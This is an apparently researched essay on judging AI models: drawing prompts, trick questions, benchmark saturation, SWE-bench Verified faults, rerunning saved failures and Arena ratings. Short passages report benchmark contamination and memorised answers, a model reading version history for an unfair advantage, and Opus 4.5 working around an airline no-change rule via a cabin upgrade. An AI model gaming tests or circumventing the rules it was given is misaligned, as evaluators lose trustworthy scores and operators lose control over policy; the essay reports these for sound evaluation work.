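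The pelican boosts ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. The largest boost for the exact pairing was GLM-5.2's, at +0.35, with a p-value of 0.12 (if there were no real boost, an estimate at least that far from zero would occur by chance 12 percent of the time). Gemini 3.5 Flash had a bicycle boost of +0.27 with a p-value of 0.022, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Castillo made 21 estimates, and about one in 20 will pass that threshold by chance. The standard correction for 21 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, which the Gemini result does not meet.

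Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was unanimous. But two others reached 20 out of 21, and 81 percent of all bicycles and 78 percent of all pelicans faced right. Props recurred in other combinations too, such as the sun in every picture of a flamingo on a boat.

This is fairly good evidence that none of the seven labs had given its model a large, private advantage on the prompt, but weak evidence about small advantages. Castillo puts the uncertainty at about ±0.6 points on average, so the test would miss a true boost of half a point more than 60% of the time. The estimates for a lab's bicycles as a whole must be more precise, because otherwise Gemini's 0.27 could not have had a p-value of 0.022.

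All the scores also come from a single judge, Luna, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same image the same score twice. Luna belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the seven contestants. This is a limited concern, because a preference for Terra's style would raise the scores of all 48 of its combinations and leave its boosts unchanged.

For the same reason, the regression can't detect training on SVG drawing in general. If Google trained Gemini on thousands of animals and vehicles, the lab term would absorb the improvement. If all seven labs prepared for the pelican on a bicycle, the combination term would absorb the effect, and the pairing would look easier than it is. The only evidence against such shared preparation is that the pairing ranked 42nd, and it might have ranked 48th without training.

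### What a changed prompt can reveal

Castillo's grid is a thorough version of a check Willison had proposed eight months earlier. Willison wrote that if a model ever produced an excellent pelican, he would test it on "all manner of creatures riding all sorts of transportation devices", and that this would catch a lab that had trained only for the pelican. In a July 2026 post linking to Castillo's experiment, he described his own checks as random and much less diligent.

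A single variation on a prompt is hard to interpret without results from other models. In April 2026, the 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B drew a pelican that Willison called outstanding for a model of its size. He then asked it for a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter, and it drew a grey, cat-like creature on a futuristic motorcycle. The model may have been prepared too narrowly, or opossums on e-scooters may just be hard to draw. GLM-5.1 had drawn a splendid one, but other models that Willison tried did not "even come close", so the prompt is probably hard. Castillo's regression uses a combination term to make this comparison for all 48 pairings.

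The choice of variation also matters. Practice at drawing pelicans and bicycles could easily carry over to flamingos and unicycles, so Qwen's success with the flamingo was a weak check. Whales and boats are less similar to the original subjects. When Haiku 5.5's reasoning showed that it recognised the pelican test, Willison asked for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars, a prompt with no vehicle. Using many variations makes the result depend less on one odd choice. Tom Gally, whose project Willison (2025) linked to, ran 30 prompts on nine leading models. But published variations can also enter training data, so Willison keeps some of his secret.

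If a model's drawings get worse on the variations by more than other models' do, that suggests narrow preparation. Equal quality across the variations suggests only that the model can draw, which it might have learned from broad training in SVG or from better training overall. A user who wants to know which will have to test it on something other than drawing. Passing the check also doesn't make the original demonstration a reliable measure of general ability again. Willison still thought Opus 4.7 was the better model, even though Qwen's flamingo was as good as its pelican.

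### Minecraft clones and car washes

In another popular demonstration, people ask a model to recreate the block-building game Minecraft from a single prompt. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, such clones spread on social media within hours, as they had for Claude Fable 5. A clone takes much more code than a pelican, and any mistake could stop it from running, so it does show something about a model's programming ability. But Willison chose the pelican because he thought nobody had drawn one in SVG, whereas programmers have been publishing Minecraft clones and tutorials for well over a decade. A model can therefore write much of a clone by following familiar code.

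Viewers also tend to judge the clone from a short video. They can see hills, trees and a player breaking blocks, but not whether the game saves the world correctly or slows down after an hour. Once several models can produce a convincing first minute, viewers can't tell them apart from the video, although the programs may differ a good deal. It would help to check a fixed list of features, or to change a rule of the game, for example by building the world from hexagonal columns or making unsupported blocks fall.

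Willison has also moved towards bigger programs. In November 2026 he began asking models for a 3D animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York, using real map data. He judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did worse than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon at turning Yonkers into a robot, although all the leading models drew good pelicans at the time. He ran the OpenAI models in OpenAI's own coding tool and the Gemini model in Google's, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

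People use trick questions for the opposite purpose, to show a strong model failing at something easy. An early favourite was how many Rs are in "strawberry". A later one asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that some models recommended walking. GPT-5.5 Pro also regularly failed one question from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, though people get that one wrong too.

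Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares these failures to human cognitive biases. It suspects that they have limited practical relevance, since a model that makes such a mistake during a larger task may well correct it. The failures are also getting harder to find. On SimpleBench, a systematic collection of similar questions, the best models' scores rose close to the human average over about a year and a half.

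A trick question is a poor way to compare two strong models, because the better one may be the one that answers too quickly. It is also easier to prepare for than a drawing, since the right answer may be a single word that a model can pick up from any discussion of the question. The best variation therefore reverses the answer. For example, someone collecting a car from the car wash should walk there, and a model that has only learned to answer "drive" to questions about car washes will get that wrong.

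## How whole benchmarks stop separating the best models

Whole benchmarks can distinguish models for longer than single prompts can, but they eventually stop working too. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to international law, stayed useful for about four years. In Lee's history of the exam, random guessing scores 25 percent, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, and GPT-3 was the best model when the exam came out in 2020, with 43.9 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7 percent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. The best scores rose by more than 42 points in the first three years and by less than four in the next two.

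Developers of leading models have since stopped reporting MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores, but warns that a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

### Why more questions only buy time

Lee suggests that the remaining differences in MMLU scores could be random noise. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain all of the differences. For two models near 90 percent, the standard error of the difference between their scores (roughly, the gap that luck alone would typically produce) is under 0.4 points. GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o is about four times that. The lead could still come from differences in prompting, which adding more questions would not remove. Stanford HAI's *AI Index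 Report 2026* (2026) lists these differences among the reasons that developers' scores are hard to compare.

Adding questions to smaller benchmarks helps, but not for long. Suppose one model fails 10 percent of the questions and its successor fails 5 percent. By the earlier formula for the number of trials, an evaluator needs about 430 questions to tell them apart reliably. Detecting the same relative improvement takes about 900 questions when the failure rates are 5 and 2.5 percent, and about 1,840 when they are 2.5 and 1.25 percent. If the odds of success keep multiplying by about 5.8 a year, as on SWE-bench Verified, failure rates near the ceiling halve every five months. Doubling the number of questions would therefore keep a benchmark useful for about five more months, and multiplying it by ten would keep it useful for about sixteen more.

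Harder questions keep a benchmark useful for longer than extra easy ones do, but models get better at the harder questions too. MMLU's lead author helped write a much harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on it rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent by April 2026.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores do not differ by a statistically reliable amount and are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel's slides on the paper (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. The definition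 of saturation does not depend on whether models match human performance, because several models can all beat people and still differ from one another.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index. Let s₁ be the best score, s_k the k-th best (they use k = 5), and n the number of tasks. Then

SE = √[(s₁(1−s₁) + s_k(1−s_k)) / n^α]

R = (s₁ − s_k) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and R is the spread of the top scores measured in standard errors. The index is close to 1 when the spread is small compared with the noise, and falls toward 0 as the spread grows. An index of 0.9 or more means very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything less very low. The exponent α, 0.5 by default, sets how much credit a benchmark gets for its size.

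The index tests only the first condition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top models are always near it. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, and the index is 0.92. LiveBench has a higher index, 0.99, although its best scores are around 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. Anyone using the index therefore also has to look at the scores.

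### SWE-bench Verified in November 2025

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical document released with the model, Anthropic compares scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.2, GPT-5.1 76.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 76.2. The spread is 4.7 points, with or without the Codex model. The index for these scores depends almost entirely on α:

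| α | Tasks the formula counts | Standard error (points) | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 58 | 0.08 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 22 | 12.3 | 0.38 | 0.86 | high |
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 | 1.81 | 0.04 | low |

The usual formula for independent tasks has α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. This value is a practical compromise rather than an estimate of how noisy the scores are, and it has odd consequences. A benchmark would need 584 tasks with α = 1, but about 341,000 with α = 0.5, for a spread of 4.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual level (R = 1.96).

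It is reasonable to count fewer than 500 tasks, because many of them resemble one another. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half come from a single project, Django, and that five projects supply more than 80 percent. But 22 is probably far too few. The formula also overstates the noise in one respect, because it treats the models as if they had attempted different tasks. They attempted the same ones, so an evaluator can compare them task by task. With α = 1, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro would be significant if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 29 percent of the tasks. The expected share would be 34 percent if their failures were unrelated, but models tend to fail the same hard tasks, so the true share is probably lower. The gap was therefore probably too large to be luck. The other four scores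 span only 1.7 points, so their order means much less.

The labels can also mislead. The index is 0.02 at R = 1.96, so a benchmark can be labelled "low" saturation even though the difference between its top models is not significant, as happens for SWE-bench Verified with α = 1.

To check how much their choices mattered, Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1. The ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks kept the same label. They report that most moved to a neighbouring label, though SWE-bench Verified in November 2025 would have skipped one, going from high to low. The index is therefore fairly reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but not for counting how many are saturated.

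By March 2026 the choice of α mattered less for SWE-bench Verified. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the top five scores were within 1.3 points. With a best score near 81 percent, the index is 0.99 with α = 0.5 and 0.77 with α = 1, both at least high. The same five models' scores spanned 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### What the saturated benchmarks have in common

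With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Raising α to 1 lowers every benchmark's index, so it could only reduce that count.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that predict saturation. When they considered all the properties together, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive and not a law of ageing. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the effect of size is partly built into the index's formula, because more items reduce the standard error and so lower the index even if the scores don't change.

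Some common precautions made no detectable difference to saturation. Benchmarks that keep their questions private were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so a moderate benefit from secrecy could easily have gone unnoticed. The result for answer format is more convincing. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than the 28 with fixed answer choices, and the two groups were of similar age.

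Differences in age make several other comparisons hard to interpret. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated and about 21 months older, so the faults may have caused the saturation, or people may have had longer to find them. Tests written by experts seemed less prone to saturation than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after years of use. But benchmarks by different types of author also differed in age, and Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert writing may help.

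A different measure, the *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for scores to rise, and how widely people still use it. Benchmarks with a reputation for being saturated averaged 0.225 on the index, compared with 0.605 for those in current use. The comparison is partly circular, because current use helps define both the groups and the index.

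### Ceilings below 100 percent

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that about 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, based on a sample that researchers checked by hand and traced to original sources where they could. A model that knew every correct answer would disagree with the answer key on many of these questions. Lee therefore puts the highest score possible without cheating at about 93 percent, which left GPT-4.1 less than three points to gain. A score above that ceiling would be a warning sign, because a model that reliably gives the key's wrong answers has probably seen the key.

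Some benchmarks may have low ceilings even if they contain no errors. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the saturation index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. Nearly all the saturated mathematics benchmarks had top scores close to perfect, but on most writing benchmarks the top scores were bunched well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to the fact that an instruction to write something doesn't determine a single right answer. He defines a task's ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input removes. More context raises the ceiling if the missing information, such as a user's preferences, exists somewhere, but not if the answer is a matter of taste. The pattern fits this theory, though it would also appear if current models were all similarly mediocre writers.

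### Tests that reject working code

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* why it had stopped reporting scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow rise.

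OpenAI selected 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The year before, Brand and Denain had estimated that share at 5 to 10 percent after examining 40 tasks that none of the five best entries had solved. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives their estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

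The most common fault is a test that is too narrow. In one task, the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests cover more than the task describes. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests check for three because the original programmers fixed all three at once.

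If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and Opus 4.5 would have solved about 97 percent of the sound tasks and Sonnet 4.5 about 92 percent. But models can pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had added it.

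OpenAI then looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models about every task, and each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, gave details of the problem and its fix. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

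The plateau ended two months later, when Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The model scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. It failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have memorised the solutions or become better at guessing what a project's programmers would name a function. Anthropic had a model rate each solution for signs of memorisation and concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement. The earlier plateau near 81 percent was therefore at least partly due to stalled progress in the models rather than a fixed limit on scores.

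### The same model with different software

As on CORE-Bench Hard, scores on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on the scaffold. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 33.2 percent with another. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3 to 70.2 percent with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent for its R1-0528 model, but it scored only 33 percent with Epoch AI's tools. Some models often failed to call those tools correctly, which ended the attempt. All three differences are larger than the 4.7 points that separated the top five scores in November 2025.

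Using one scaffold for every model makes the comparison more even, but it may still favour the models whose developers trained them with similar tools. Scores from different dates are also hard to compare if the scaffold changes. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it reran the key models and left the older results out of its main graph.

A model's score also depends on the computer that runs the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found that tight memory limits made results unreliable, affecting them by up to 13 percent. Doubling the resources for every model cut memory-related failures to below 1 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* also reports that better hosting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 54.2 to 56.7 percent and GPT-5.1's from 47.6 to 48.6 percent, though neither model had changed.

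The choice of tasks seems to matter less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score from a public leaderboard without those 16 tasks, and the score fell from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

### A task mastered or an instrument worn out

Saturation can mean either that models have mastered a skill or that a benchmark's scores no longer reflect real differences in ability. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation a success if the benchmark is a valid test of the skill and models have mastered it. Brand and Denain took the first view of SWE-bench Verified in June 2025, when they wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. About 90 percent of the tasks would take an experienced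 engineer less than an hour. OpenAI took the second view eight months later. Developers who base safety decisions on such scores need to know which view is right.

New tasks of the same kind can help show whether a model's skill carries over to other problems. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 76.2 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages. Most of its skill therefore seems to carry over, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. Its 52 percent on SWE-bench Pro is weaker evidence about this because those problems are much harder.

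Looking at how a model reached its answers also helps. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 wrongly arrived at 27903/32768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which for that fraction is 60,671, but the model answered 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and found that rephrased AIME questions and solutions had stayed in the training data despite its efforts to remove them.

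A saturated benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones. τ²-bench tests how well a model handles customer service. On its telecom section, Opus 4.5 scored 98.2 percent, and Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 98. Those scores are too close to rank the three models, but all three are far ahead of the older Opus 4.1, which scored 71.5. *EvalSafetyGap* describes this use of a saturated benchmark as a coarse filter.

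Faults in the airline section of τ²-bench hid a gap of about ten points between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which both scored about 70 percent. One rule barred passengers with basic economy tickets from changing their flights, and models were supposed to refuse such requests. Opus 4.5 found that these passengers could upgrade their cabin, and that passengers in the better cabin could change flights. It made the upgrade and then changed the flights, which the benchmark marked as a failure. After Anthropic corrected this and other faults, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 percent. However, Anthropic made the corrections itself, and some of them concern a loophole its own model found, so it would be better if another group confirmed the size of the gap.

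## Saving failed tasks and rerunning them on new models

When demonstrations have become too easy, the simplest remedy is to keep a list of tasks the current model fails and try them on its successor. Ethan Mollick recommended this in *Gradually, then Suddenly* (One Useful Thing, 2024). His "impossibility list" was for things that AI cannot do today but "can almost do", such as inventing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. Tasks far beyond the current model are less useful, because the next model will probably fail them too.

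Mollick describes a recent case of his own, in which he asked models to graph camera sales from figures in an old PDF. GPT-4, which had done poorly on similar tasks earlier that year, again produced nonsense, while the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost flawless. He describes only one attempt by each model, but he gave the old and new models the same task.

Willison (2024) quoted Mollick's advice on his blog that July and repeated it in November 2025, when he asked developers for prompts that Sonnet 4.5 failed and Opus 4.5 passed.

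### What developers have published

Seventeen days after that request, OpenAI published something close to it for its own models. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) shows how GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 responded to the same prompts, which asked for a workforce planning spreadsheet, labels on a picture of a motherboard, and help after a missed flight connection. The examples don't quite show failures followed by successes. OpenAI describes the new spreadsheet as more sophisticated and the travel help as more complete, but gives no rule for what would count as passing. On the motherboard, it acknowledges that both models make clear mistakes.

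OpenAI also chose the examples and doesn't say how many attempts it made. If two equally good models each succeed at a task half the time, the old one will fail and the new one succeed in a quarter of single-attempt comparisons. Someone with 20 such prompts could expect five to look like improvements.

Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5 had made a broader claim, that testers found that tasks "near-impossible for Sonnet 4.5" were now within reach. Willison wrote a year later that this claim "held up". But it describes a kind of task, such as fixing a bug that spans several systems, and doesn't include a prompt that a reader could run on both models.

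### An unchanged model will pass some of its old failures

Suppose a user saves 40 tasks that the old model failed on a single try, and the old model's true success rate on those tasks is 50 percent. A new model that is no better will solve about 20 of them. The user will see about 20 successes, up from zero, but the old model would also have solved about 20 on a second try, because many of its first failures were due to chance.

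In practice, success rates differ between tasks. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the user saves only tasks that the old model has failed k times in a row, the old model's expected success rate on the next attempt at a saved task is 1/(k + 2). That is 33 percent after one failure, 17 percent after four and 10 percent after eight. The expected rate is lower if models nearly always or nearly never solve most tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

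Professional benchmarks that select for failure have the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is lenient, since a question that each of the five models answers correctly 97 percent of the time would still pass it 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46).

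The five best models in their results were correct on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts. Some of that is probably due to progress, but none of the 18 models they tested was also used as a filter, so the results can't show how much. They aimed to measure consistency rather than progress.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter, rejecting any question that leading models answered correctly. A model used in such a filter will score low partly because the questions it could answer were removed. Its successor wasn't used in the filter, so the difference between their scores exaggerates the improvement.

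### Twelve tasks to three

The correction is to rerun the old model at the same time as the new one, and to leave the original failures out of the count. Suppose the results for 40 saved tasks are:

| | Old model solves it | Old model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New model solves it** | 10 | 12 |
| **New model fails** | 3 | 15 |

If the models are equally good at these tasks, a task that only one of them solves is equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. The new model won 12 of 15 tosses. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

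p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets count the ways one model can win 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 15. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result is below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is fair evidence that the new model is better at these tasks.

The formula leaves out the 10 tasks that both models solved and the 15 that both failed, because they favour neither model. They do affect the estimated size of the improvement. The new model solved 22 tasks and the old one 13, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. If the set had 400 tasks and the same 15 disagreements, p would still be 0.035, but the gap would be about 2 points.

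Counting the original failures as the old model's results would be a serious mistake. In the earlier example, where the new model was no better, this would give 20 tasks solved only by the new model and none solved only by the old one, with a p-value of about two in a million. If both models were rerun, each would be the only one to solve about 10 tasks.

Small task sets rarely establish which model is better. Even if one model wins all five disagreements, p = 0.06, so significance requires at least six. If the new model would win 80 percent of disagreements in the long run, a set that produces 15 of them still has only about a 65 percent chance of reaching significance.

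Running each model several times per task reduces the effect of luck. The user can run each model five times, count the one with more successes as the winner of that task, and ignore ties. Each task should still count only once, since repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result.

The old model may no longer be available for a rerun. OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT for only three months after GPT-5.2 came out. Kelly and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google was already redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. So it makes sense to run the current model five more times when saving a task, and to keep the answers.

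Willison describes a failure that later became a success, but he didn't rerun the same task. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 built him a game about a raccoon heist that "played really poorly", and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's version was dull after 90 seconds. In September he reassured an audience that designing a fun game still took a human. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a different game, about strategy, "a LOT more fun", and it succeeded after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing. He doesn't describe giving the earlier models the same instruction or the same 12 hours, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new model.

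### What a list of failures leaves out

Rerunning the old model removes the effect of luck, but the list of saved failures is still biased against the old model. Two equally good models might each reliably solve 70 of 100 tasks. Both solve the same 50, each solves 20 that the other can't, and neither solves the other 10. A user who saved the old model's 30 failures would find that the new model solves 20 of them and the old model solves none, however many times they ran each one. The paired test would strongly favour the new model because the list leaves out the 20 tasks that only the old model solves.

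The user therefore needs some tasks that the old model passed. Choosing tasks before either model has tried them, for example by saving every tenth real job, would be better still. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends keeping one set of difficult tasks to measure improvement and another set that the current agent nearly always passes, to check whether a new version has got worse.

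A list of failed tasks will also include faulty ones. Kelly and colleagues confirmed that at least three of four people could answer the starting question in each of 251 families of related questions. They then checked the families and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers and variations that changed the task. Anthropic warns that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. It advises proving that the task is possible by writing a reference solution that passes every check.

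### Running the comparison

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. It argues that this is enough early in an agent's development, when each change has a large effect, but that detecting smaller effects may require more tasks and harder ones. The difference between two successive leading models may well be one of these smaller effects.

The user should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any answers. Anthropic's standard is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Even professional benchmarks can fall short of it. CORE-Bench marked the answer 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and the instructions for some of METR's tasks were to reach a certain score, but only models that exceeded it passed.

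The prompts should stay private, for the same reason that Willison keeps some of his drawing prompts secret. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Private storage doesn't fully protect the prompts, since a company that hosts a model receives every prompt its users send.

Each attempt needs a clean copy of the files. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project's version history, which contained earlier attempts. Both models should also have the same tools and comparable effort settings, which official comparisons don't always provide. In most of its published benchmarks, OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a new top setting called "xhigh" and GPT-5.1 at "high", its highest setting. That comparison helps someone choose between the two products at their best, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of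 the higher setting.

If a person grades the answers, someone else or a short script should first remove the models' names and shuffle the order. A grader who expects the new model to be better may otherwise grade it more leniently. In July 2026, Willison released smevals, a tool that runs small private test sets and keeps the runs separate from the grading. If a pass rule is wrong, the user can correct it and regrade both models' saved answers.

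A task that both models pass on every run can move to the set that checks for decline. Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on testing AI systems, suggests that a pass rate of 70 percent may be more meaningful than 100 percent. Because the list keeps changing, the user has to run both models on the same version of it instead of comparing this year's score with last year's.

### One person's list

A programmer's list of failed tasks may show that a new model is better at database work, but not whether it is better at legal drafting. The list also contains only the failures the programmer noticed. If an older model gave a wrong answer that looked right, the programmer would not have saved the task, so rerunning the list won't show that a new model gets it right.

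Progress on saved failures also overstates the change in everyday work. If the old model handles 90 percent of a user's jobs, and the new one solves half of the rest without getting worse at anything, the overall success rate rises by only five percentage points. Similarly, in the system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes safety tests built around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and says the error rates do not represent average use.

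A company can test a wider range of work by collecting tasks from many employees. In a December 2024 post that Willison reproduced, Mollick asked whether firms had assigned people, including non-technical staff, to run each new model through internal benchmarks. But more tasks won't help if they are all the wrong kind. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests required code to be written in a single attempt and didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks, so the company built new tests.

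### Does it take months to judge a model?

Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, argues that nobody knows how good a model is when it comes out, including the lab that built it. He distrusts benchmarks because developers have strong reasons to aim for high scores. He is fairly confident that big labs won't release a model without some benchmarks on which it beats its competitors, so high scores are no evidence that a particular release is good. He also distrusts quick trials, such as asking models to draw a pelican on a bicycle. If one model puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, he asks which is better. Using a model for real work tests it slowly, because the user has to understand a problem well enough to judge the solution.

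His main example is GPT-5, which had a poor reception. Three months later, he considered it very strong at working with tools and preferred GPT-5-Codex to any other model for programming. But GPT-5-Codex is a derivative of GPT-5, so his opinion may have changed partly because the model was better, not because he needed longer to judge the original. Opus 4.5 is a clearer example because the model was the same throughout the six weeks Willison took to decide it was a turning point. Its benchmark scores had correctly put it ahead of Sonnet 4.5 on the first day, but Goedecke could fairly answer that nearly every new model arrives with better scores than the last.

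Saved tasks avoid much of the delay Goedecke describes because most of the effort comes before the new model's release. The user has already worked on the problem, knows what a good answer looks like and has written the pass rule. Anthropic says that teams with their own tests can upgrade in days while others need weeks, though it offers no figures and has an interest in quick upgrades. Even a team with tests can misjudge a model at first, as Qodo did. Goedecke is probably right about people who start from nothing on release day, and about abilities that nobody thought to test.

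He also suggests that users may stop noticing progress once models are better than they are. He would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s, and he thinks that without an objective measure of chess ability, later programs would have seemed no better to him. This is a serious problem when the user can't check the result, as with strategic advice or a subtle argument, but it matters less when checking the work is easier than doing it. A programmer can run tests on code she could not have written, and a weak chess player can have two programs play each other and count the wins.

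## Rating models by comparison and on a common scale

Evaluators can compare two language models by giving both the same prompt and asking people to pick the better answer. Many such choices show which model people prefer. This method doesn't need a rule for what counts as a pass, and the prompts can change every day. Another method puts results from ordinary benchmarks on one scale, so that evaluators can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

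### From votes to ratings

The standard way to turn such choices into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A model three times as strong as another wins 75 percent of the time. If A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A should beat C with odds of six to one, or 86 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. The Elo ratings that chess players use put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale:

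Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(a/b)

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger side, and a lead of 100 points means that the stronger side wins 64 percent of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes before the site reveals their names (Peter Gostev, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a 2026 talk about Arena's data). Arena has collected more than 5.5 million votes on text models since 2023.

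In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. At those ratings, the first should beat the fourth 53 percent of the time. A year earlier, the gap between first and fourth was about 97 points, which implies a win rate of 64 percent. With the same risks of error as in the earlier calculations, detecting a gap of 22 points takes about 2,000 direct votes, and detecting the 8 points between Anthropic and xAI takes about 15,000. A popular website can collect that many votes, but few individuals could.

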